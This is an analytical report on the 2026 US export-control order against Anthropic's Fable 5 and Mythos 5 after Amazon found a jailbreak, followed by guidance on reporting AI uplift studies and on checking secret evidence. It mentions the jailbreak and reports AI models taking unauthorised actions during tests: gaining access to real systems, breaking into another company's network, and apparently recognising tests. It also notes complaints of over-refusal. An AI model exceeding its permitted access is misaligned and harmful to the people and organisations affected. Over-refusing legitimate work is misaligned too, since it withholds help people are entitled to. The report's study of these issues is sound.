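Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

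Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, ran its own tests that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

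Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no explanation beyond a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off worldwide by about 10 p.m.

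Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### What Amazon's finding meant

Nobody denies that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The argument is over how much that mattered.

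David Sacks, who still had an advisory role, gave the administration's side in a post that weekend. According to Fortune (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks called the jailbreak serious and said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

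Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic did resist requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, and officials seem to have treated this as a refusal to do anything. But if the company had 90 minutes to "fix it or withdraw it", it had little choice, because nobody can build and test a new safeguard that quickly.

Anthropic had argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. On 30 June, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration.

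This is the kind of comparison the 2023 chatbot exercise at MIT lacked. It suggests that the jailbreak gave users very little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and because Amazon's report is not public, outsiders have had to rely on the few people who have seen it.

Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security. She helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the behaviour described in the report was ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control. The administration's response was largely personal. According to Axios,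 officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by Sunday 14 June, and that the total soon reached nearly 150. According to SC Media, they argued that models like Fable 5 were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that defenders needed them. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought Amazon's findings were not specific to Anthropic's models.

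The letter's nearly 150 signatures are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and she noted that her colleagues had signed without seeing it. The letter shows that many specialists thought the restriction would harm defence whatever the report contained.

An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. If so, Amazon's results alone were a weak reason for the order, because weaker models could match them. Officials could still have feared that someone who got past one safeguard would get past the others and reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic's comparison does not address that fear, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained.

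Anthropic said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. No one had found one by 30 June either, but the company expected someone to do so eventually and said that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. So if the administration wanted a guarantee, no company could provide one.

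The administration was right that Anthropic could do something about the jailbreak. By 30 June the company had trained a new filter that it said stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But the filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, as Moussouris had suggested in writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders.

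### How a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department's order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It exempted US citizens and permanent residents, but not Anthropic's foreign employees.

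Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter. The company could be sure of complying only by blocking all users, including the Americans the order did not cover.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, without consulting the public first. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

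Lawyers doubted that the law allowed the letter's restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its restrictions to foreign nationals from every country. An export-control expert quoted by Reuters said the letter also cited a power to control emerging technologies that the department had never used before.

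A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Fable 5's users send and receive text, but they never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

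One argument for the government was that access to a model's answers can transfer some of its technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of them, a practice known as distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested another. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items such as software for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might include some. He considered the government's authority plausible but doubted that it would support a ban on all foreign access. An essay in the *Harvard Law Review* countered that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that the mere possibility of extracting technology had not previously counted as releasing it.

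A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which made a court ruling much less urgent. The legal doubts don't show how dangerous the jailbreak was, since officials can use the wrong law to deal with a real threat.

### Other reasons for the order

Officials had been considering export controls before Amazon's researchers found anything. In the spring, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations it wanted to let use the earlier Mythos model. Officials approved the list, then learned that about 50 more organisations had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. heise's *Anthropic*, citing *Wired*, identifies it as SK Telecom, which denied any ties. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access quickly when the government asked.

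The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls when Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Herrera and Nolan. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the anonymously sourced report makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. But the White House gave Axios a similar account, saying it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over access to Mythos.

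Concern about foreign access explains parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. Amazon complained about safeguards on the public model, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Lutnick gave the risk of use by foreign military intelligence as the reason for the order in his letter. When the department began restoring access on 26 June, it started with Mythos 5, the less protected model, for a list of approved organisations in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would end up with the wrong people.

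The letter's wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule that Lutnick cited is about military intelligence, so he would have had to mention military intelligence whatever his real concern was. Anthropic also said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak and the controls, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

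The third possible cause is the feud between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before given a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, saying events had proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out. Sacks denied that the earlier conflict had played any part.

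Several facts support his denial. The White House had led efforts to repair the relationship, had approved the list of 111 organisations and, by Anthropic's account, had cleared Fable 5 for release. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But the government made that request before a public launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after one. It also made the request only after two weeks of complaints that officials had singled Anthropic out.

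Amazon's report best explains the timing, since officials had threatened controls but did not impose them until Jassy called. The dispute over Mythos access probably explains why they were considering such a drastic measure. The feud's effect is harder to assess, but it may have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it said the jailbreak was minor. One official told Axios, "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance", and added that Anthropic had "screwed" the people who did.

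Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is paraphrasing them in its own favour, and even very strong safeguards might be too weak for a model this capable. But the government has not publicly explained how its own testers' opinion fits with the order.

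On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction. Officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call, after Anthropic had told them that other models could do the same thing. They cut off a product that the company says had reached hundreds of millions of people, and they took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to repair software. The worry about foreign access was a better reason to act, but it supported limits on particular organisations, not on every foreign national. Secret intelligence could change this judgment, but only if it were much more alarming than anything officials have described.

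### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June set out three commitments by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department said it could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its word.

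Anthropic's own account is more specific. The company promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping with the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the new protections, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to show the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. Anthropic had already been doing some of this with federal testers for nearly two years, so it gave up less than the list suggests.

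Neither side conceded the original point. Anthropic still maintained that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous, and Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the result *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

It is unclear from the public record why the government backed down. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that officials never confirmed this. The new filter and the commitments gave the administration a way to lift the order without admitting a mistake. Anthropic also had reason to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week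 government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off the company's products.

### Allies and Congress

Foreign governments and companies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in important systems, and the order cut off allies as well as rivals. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to disable AI systems the US military depends on. Just Security points out the awkward contrast with the order, which did something similar to US allies.

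Members of Congress in both parties reacted cautiously. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but should avoid hurting American companies and defenders. Angus King, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known dislike of Anthropic.

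On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked which tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether officials had followed a legal requirement to consult other agencies. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an order issued by this kind of letter did not need one.

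Five Democratic senators addressed the shutdown's effect on competition in a letter on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They feared that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. They still wanted the government to act. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's network. According to the senators, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many requests. The letter called for a law with public standards.

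### Whether a procedure now exists

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for the June order's voluntary review framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

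The day before, groups including the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity had asked Trump to release it. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups accepted that officials might need to keep some parts secret, but argued that smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies knew the rules.

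At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing the commitment and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

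The government can still send another letter. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. By the end of September, the government had published no explanation of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, how long a company would have to fix it, or how the company could appeal. The open letter from security leaders had asked for "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, but the government has not committed to using one.

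## How to report an uplift result

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much one jailbreak added to tools that anyone could already use, and nobody published a measurement that outsiders could fully check. Researchers run uplift studies to supply such measurements. But people have drawn opposite conclusions from the chatbot trials of 2025, partly because a ratio or the phrase "no significant difference" means little without the details of the study.

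### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have long had a shared checklist, CONSORT, for reporting randomised trials. AI evaluators had no widely used equivalent when McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for the biological and chemical tests that companies describe when they release a model. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A grader scores a report on 28 criteria, awarding a point, half a point or nothing for each.

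A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, not that its test was good or its model safe. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws. The criteria apply to benchmarks, which are tests a model takes alone, and not to studies with human participants. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional advice and suggest borrowing from CONSORT and similar rules, as Hong and colleagues did for the Active Site laboratory trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has since set out 33 guidelines for trials in which people use AI.

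*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. It notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, but argues for publishing more so that a wider range of experts could suggest better methods.

Researchers still have to make hard choices that a checklist can't settle. From their interviews, Paskov and colleagues identified nine recurring problems in uplift studies. They consider only one of these, models that change during a study, to be new. The other eight have precedents in older fields, but for four of them the usual remedies no longer work well enough. One of the four is keeping the control group from using AI, which is hard now that AI is built into so many ordinary tools.

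### Who took part and what they could use

"Novice" can mean a philosophy graduate or a biology undergraduate who has never worked in a laboratory. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to state how they defined the word, how they recruited participants, and how much participants already knew about the subject and AI. Experience with AI matters because a beginner may not know what to ask. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone at an AI company who expected a complete newcomer to gain little from a chatbot but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

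Training can reduce that problem but can also create another. If only the chatbot group gets lessons, the lessons may also teach some biology and inflate the result. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training all participants before splitting them into groups.

How participants are paid also affects the results. Researchers often offer bonuses for success because real attackers may be highly motivated. But a bonus also gives people in the control group a reason to use AI secretly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study of written questions and computer exercises, most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus, so they had little reason to cheat but perhaps also less reason to persist.

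A reader also needs to know exactly what the control group could use. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the trial's laptops and network, and let people read discussion forums but not post on them. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Secret AI use in the control group generally makes uplift look smaller than it is, and so does giving that group more help. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about gave the control group human experts or other software, and a chatbot usually adds less for people who already have an expert's help than for people who have only a search engine.

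Researchers should name the exact models and state which safeguards were active. Walsh (2024) criticised RAND's early study of attack planning for not naming its chatbots, which made the results harder to compare with others. The Active Site trial ran with the biological filters off, so it measured how much the models could help someone who had bypassed those filters. Participants in the computer study used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Models can also change partway through a trial, which even a precise list may not show. Active Site's chatbot group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

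Small details of a task can change the size of the effect. For one exercise in the computer study, the organisers gave everyone the published paper that the exercise was based on. The researchers acknowledge that this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because the control group no longer had to find the most useful source. Scoring rules can also hide differences. Walsh points out that in OpenAI's 2024 study, people who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

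Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever measure suits them. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before participants began. After the trial ended, they lowered the amount of harmless virus that counted as success, but they did not yet know who was in which group, and they disclosed the change. That is a reasonable way to handle a threshold that turned out to be unrealistic.

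### From a task to real harm

Even a well-run trial may be weak evidence of how likely an attack is. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes a review of what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years.

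Active Site's participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or combine their separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that any of them could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project alone. Written tasks resemble an attack even less, and many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought them highly dubious substitutes for a real attack.

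A study that leaves out steps can understate the danger as well as overstate it. Suppose a project has four independent steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. A tool that doubles the chance on one step raises this to 2 in 10,000, which is still very unlikely, but a tool that doubles the chance on every step raises it to 16 in 10,000. The total risk also depends on how many people try, which an uplift study does not measure.

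STREAM asks evaluators to describe the threat they have in mind: who the attacker is, what kind of weapon they want, and which obstacle the AI might remove. Readers can then judge whether the test is relevant to that threat.

### A worked example

In the Active Site trial, four of 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of 76 without. The success rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79. From that ratio alone, a reader might conclude that chatbots reduced a novice's chances by about a fifth.

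A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the ratio. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The usual method for a ratio uses logarithms:

- The natural logarithm of 0.79 is about −0.24.
- Its standard error, which measures the random variation, is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65.
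- Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96, the standard figure for a 95% interval, gives 1.28, so the interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −1.51 to 1.04.
- Converting back gives a ratio between 0.22 and 2.83.

The published interval is slightly narrower, at 0.24 to 2.62, because Hong and colleagues used a different formula. The largest terms in the standard error, 1/4 and 1/5, come from the number of successes. The result is so imprecise because only nine of the 153 participants finished.

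The next step is to work out how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. If chatbots truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten of the 77 people with chatbots would be expected to finish. But if five people in the internet group finished, the chatbot group would need at least 13 successes for the difference to be significant under the researchers' test. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, the trial would detect a true doubling only about 29% of the time. A conventional two-sided test, which also tests whether chatbots lowered the success rate, would detect it about 27% of the time.

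Hong and colleagues give a power of 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures). That would raise the success rate to 12.3%, slightly less than double, so they probably assumed a less strict test. By any of these figures, a trial of this size would usually miss a doubling of the success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting one with a two-sided test, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

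### What "no significant difference" means

The result supports the statement that this trial did not show that chatbots helped novices complete the core tasks. The interval also shows that, for these people and models, a tripling of the success rate is hard to reconcile with the data. The result does not show that chatbots made no difference, and it is even weaker evidence that they do not increase the risk of a biological attack.

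Researchers can sometimes make a stronger claim from a null result if they decide beforehand what size of effect would matter. The whole interval in the Active Site result lies below three, so it would have been fairly reassuring if officials had been worried only about a tripling, but would have left the question open if they had been worried about a doubling.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance. Walsh notes that with many more participants, the same small differences in the RAND and OpenAI studies could have been significant. Whether OpenAI's result was significant depended on how strictly the company corrected for running several tests. In each case the size of the effect would have been the same, so readers need the estimate and its interval whether or not the result was significant.

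Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer detailed description to significance tests, argue that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision. But companies do make nearly yes-or-no decisions, as when Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide in 2025 whether their models needed stronger safeguards. Researchers can inform such decisions by publishing an estimate with an interval alongside the description, without reducing the whole study to a pass or a fail.

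### Ratios and rates

Researchers could report the rise in novices' accuracy in the computer study, from about 5% to 17%, as a ratio of 3.4 or as a gain of 12 percentage points. The ratio, or relative uplift, hides the starting point. The difference between the rates, or absolute uplift, shows how many more successes to expect. The same ratio can describe very different situations:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
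|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34% | 3.4 times | 0.24 percentage points |
| 5% | 17% | 3.4 times | 12 percentage points |
| 25% | 85% | 3.4 times | 60 percentage points |

In the last row, AI lets most people do a task that most would otherwise fail, while in the first row nearly everyone still fails. Even so, a small absolute uplift can matter if the harm is severe and many people try, since 0.24 percentage points means 24 more successes in 10,000 attempts. The ratio and the absolute uplift can also rank studies differently. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of written attack plans, average scores rose from 25% to 63%. The ratio was only 2.5, but the gap of 38 percentage points was about three times the gap in the computer study.

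The computer study's own headline figure was 4.16, not 3.4. A published ratio can differ from the ratio of the raw rates for several legitimate reasons. One is the order in which researchers average and divide. Imagine two sets of questions of equal size. Chatbots raise accuracy from 8% to 24% on the first set and from 2% to 10% on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 5% to 17%, a ratio of 3.4. But the ratios for the two sets are 3 and 5, which average 4. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic and are not the study's own.)

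Researchers may also use a statistical model to adjust for question difficulty or participant ability, or report odds instead of rates. A rise from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.9. These figures are all correct, but they measure slightly different things.

Statistical modelling can even reverse the direction of a result. Active Site's raw ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, but its Bayesian model gave 1.32 because it also used data from the other tasks, most of which favoured the chatbot group. Someone who saw only the second figure might think more chatbot users had completed the core tasks, when fewer had. Researchers should publish the counts next to any modelled ratio and say whether they planned the model before seeing the data.

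### How long a result lasts

An uplift result applies to the models tested and to people with the participants' level of skill, and both change quickly. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they might use the same model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on that later skill, because a model may stay in use long after the test.

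Comparison groups change as well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a METR study of programmers. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. When the researchers began a new experiment that August, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the new data were likely to understate its benefits. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. They concluded that the new data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

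Researchers can instead give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make the same program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, nobody has to work without AI, and researchers can reuse the task when a new model comes out.

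Comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide the total gain across several models. Three successive gains of 1.4 times might each look modest, but together they would multiply to about 2.7 times. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the first model they tested.

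Written tests go out of date too. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer help distinguish between models. The tasks that are still useful showed recent gains, mostly on difficult problems that may be relevant to real-world risks. A flat score on an old test may therefore mean that the test has become too easy, not that progress has stopped.

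STREAM deals with this partly by asking companies to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For models with downloadable weights, which a company cannot recall, the period is 12 to 24 months. An uplift study could include a similar forecast and list the changes that should prompt a new test, such as a model that no longer makes the mistakes that held participants back.

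### Saying in advance what would change the conclusion

Evaluators can also make their conclusions easier to trust by committing before the test to how they will interpret the scores. STREAM asks them to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores in advance. It also asks what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. Without such a commitment, a company can explain away a worrying score, and a critic can dismiss a reassuring one.

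Choosing the measure in advance stops people from later picking whichever one suits their argument. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company that tells British and American government testers beforehand that it will raise its model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. A rise from 5% to 17% would not meet that condition, but it would easily meet one that required a doubling.

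A test may reveal something nobody expected, so evaluators can change the interpretation they committed to if they disclose the change and explain it. STREAM also asks companies to disclose notable disagreements among their evaluators and how long the team had to consider the results before the model's release. A confident conclusion deserves less weight if the team had only two days to reach it.

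### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials and companies may worry that wide intervals and open disagreement will make people stop listening. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested a version of this worry in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments varied whether and how a text mentioned uncertainty about a fact or figure. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range.

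This is encouraging, but the experiments covered subjects such as immigration and global warming, not a company's claims about the dangers of its own product. They also measured trust among ordinary readers. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model may react differently. Still, the results suggest that reporting "between 0.24 and 2.62 times" is better than vaguely warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

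### Two model summaries

A short summary of Active Site's null result could read:

> In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks similar to some of those needed to make a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading chatbots with their biological filters off. Four of 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without (6.6%). The trial was too small to show whether chatbots helped. Their true effect on the completion rate could plausibly be anything from a three-quarters cut to an increase of about 2.6 times, and the trial had less than a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The result does not apply to trained scientists or newer models, and the trial did not test whether anyone could complete a whole project.

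A summary of the computer study's positive result could read:

> In 2025, novices attempted difficult biology questions and computer exercises, either with chatbots and the internet or with the internet alone. They got about 17% right with chatbots and about 5% without. The study's main estimate, which was probably calculated differently, is that chatbots made novices 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Chatbots clearly improved their answers, but most were still wrong. Only ten people did most of the written questions, and nobody did any laboratory work, so the study cannot show whether chatbots would help a novice make a biological weapon. Newer models may give different results.

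## How to settle a dispute when details cannot be published

Good reporting does less to settle a dispute when the most important details are unsafe to publish, as they often are for a jailbreak, an unpatched software flaw or a method for altering a virus. Critics cannot check details that are withheld, but publishing them may help people who want to cause harm. The US biosecurity board faced this problem in 2011, when it wanted only approved scientists to see the full bird flu methods, but nobody could build a system for sharing them.

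Companies also keep information secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, while some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding either kind leaves critics equally uninformed, but commercial sensitivity is a weaker excuse when the company is asking the public to accept a claim about danger.

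### Why exact replication is often impossible

To repeat an AI test exactly, an evaluator needs the same model with the same safeguards and surrounding software. Companies retire models, alter them without notice or limit them to selected customers. The company may still have the old version, but outsiders can use it only if the company gives them access.

A failed attempt to reproduce a result means little without enough runs, because the same model behaves differently from one run to the next. In July 2026 the UK institute AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that is the true rate, a critic who ran the test five times would have about a 30% chance of seeing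 no such actions, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing them at least once.

Researchers can establish what happened without running anything again by reanalysing stored transcripts, the records of what a model was given, wrote and did. This depends on someone finding the right records. The SecureBio and RAND team did much the same with the notebooks from the Active Site trial.

On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts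 for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wider search is reassuring, but a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Outsiders could not check the method by reading a few thousand random transcripts, because incidents this rare would almost certainly not be among them. A better check would be for them to hide realistic fake incidents in the records and count how many the search finds.

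Evaluators can also give the same task to newer models. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The lower rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Such results can help officials make rules for current models, but they can't show that the original finding was wrong.

When the details of a human uplift study cannot be published, the best substitute is usually a new trial under a protocol that both sides accept. The new trial has to recruit new people and will probably use newer models, so it tests the same question without exactly repeating the experiment. Few disputes will justify such a trial, given the time and money that the Active Site trial required.

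### Independent reviewers with confidential access

A company can let outsiders see the secret evidence and publish their conclusions without revealing it. METR has published reviews of this kind since October 2025, when it assessed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on non-public evidence from documents, written answers and interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once.

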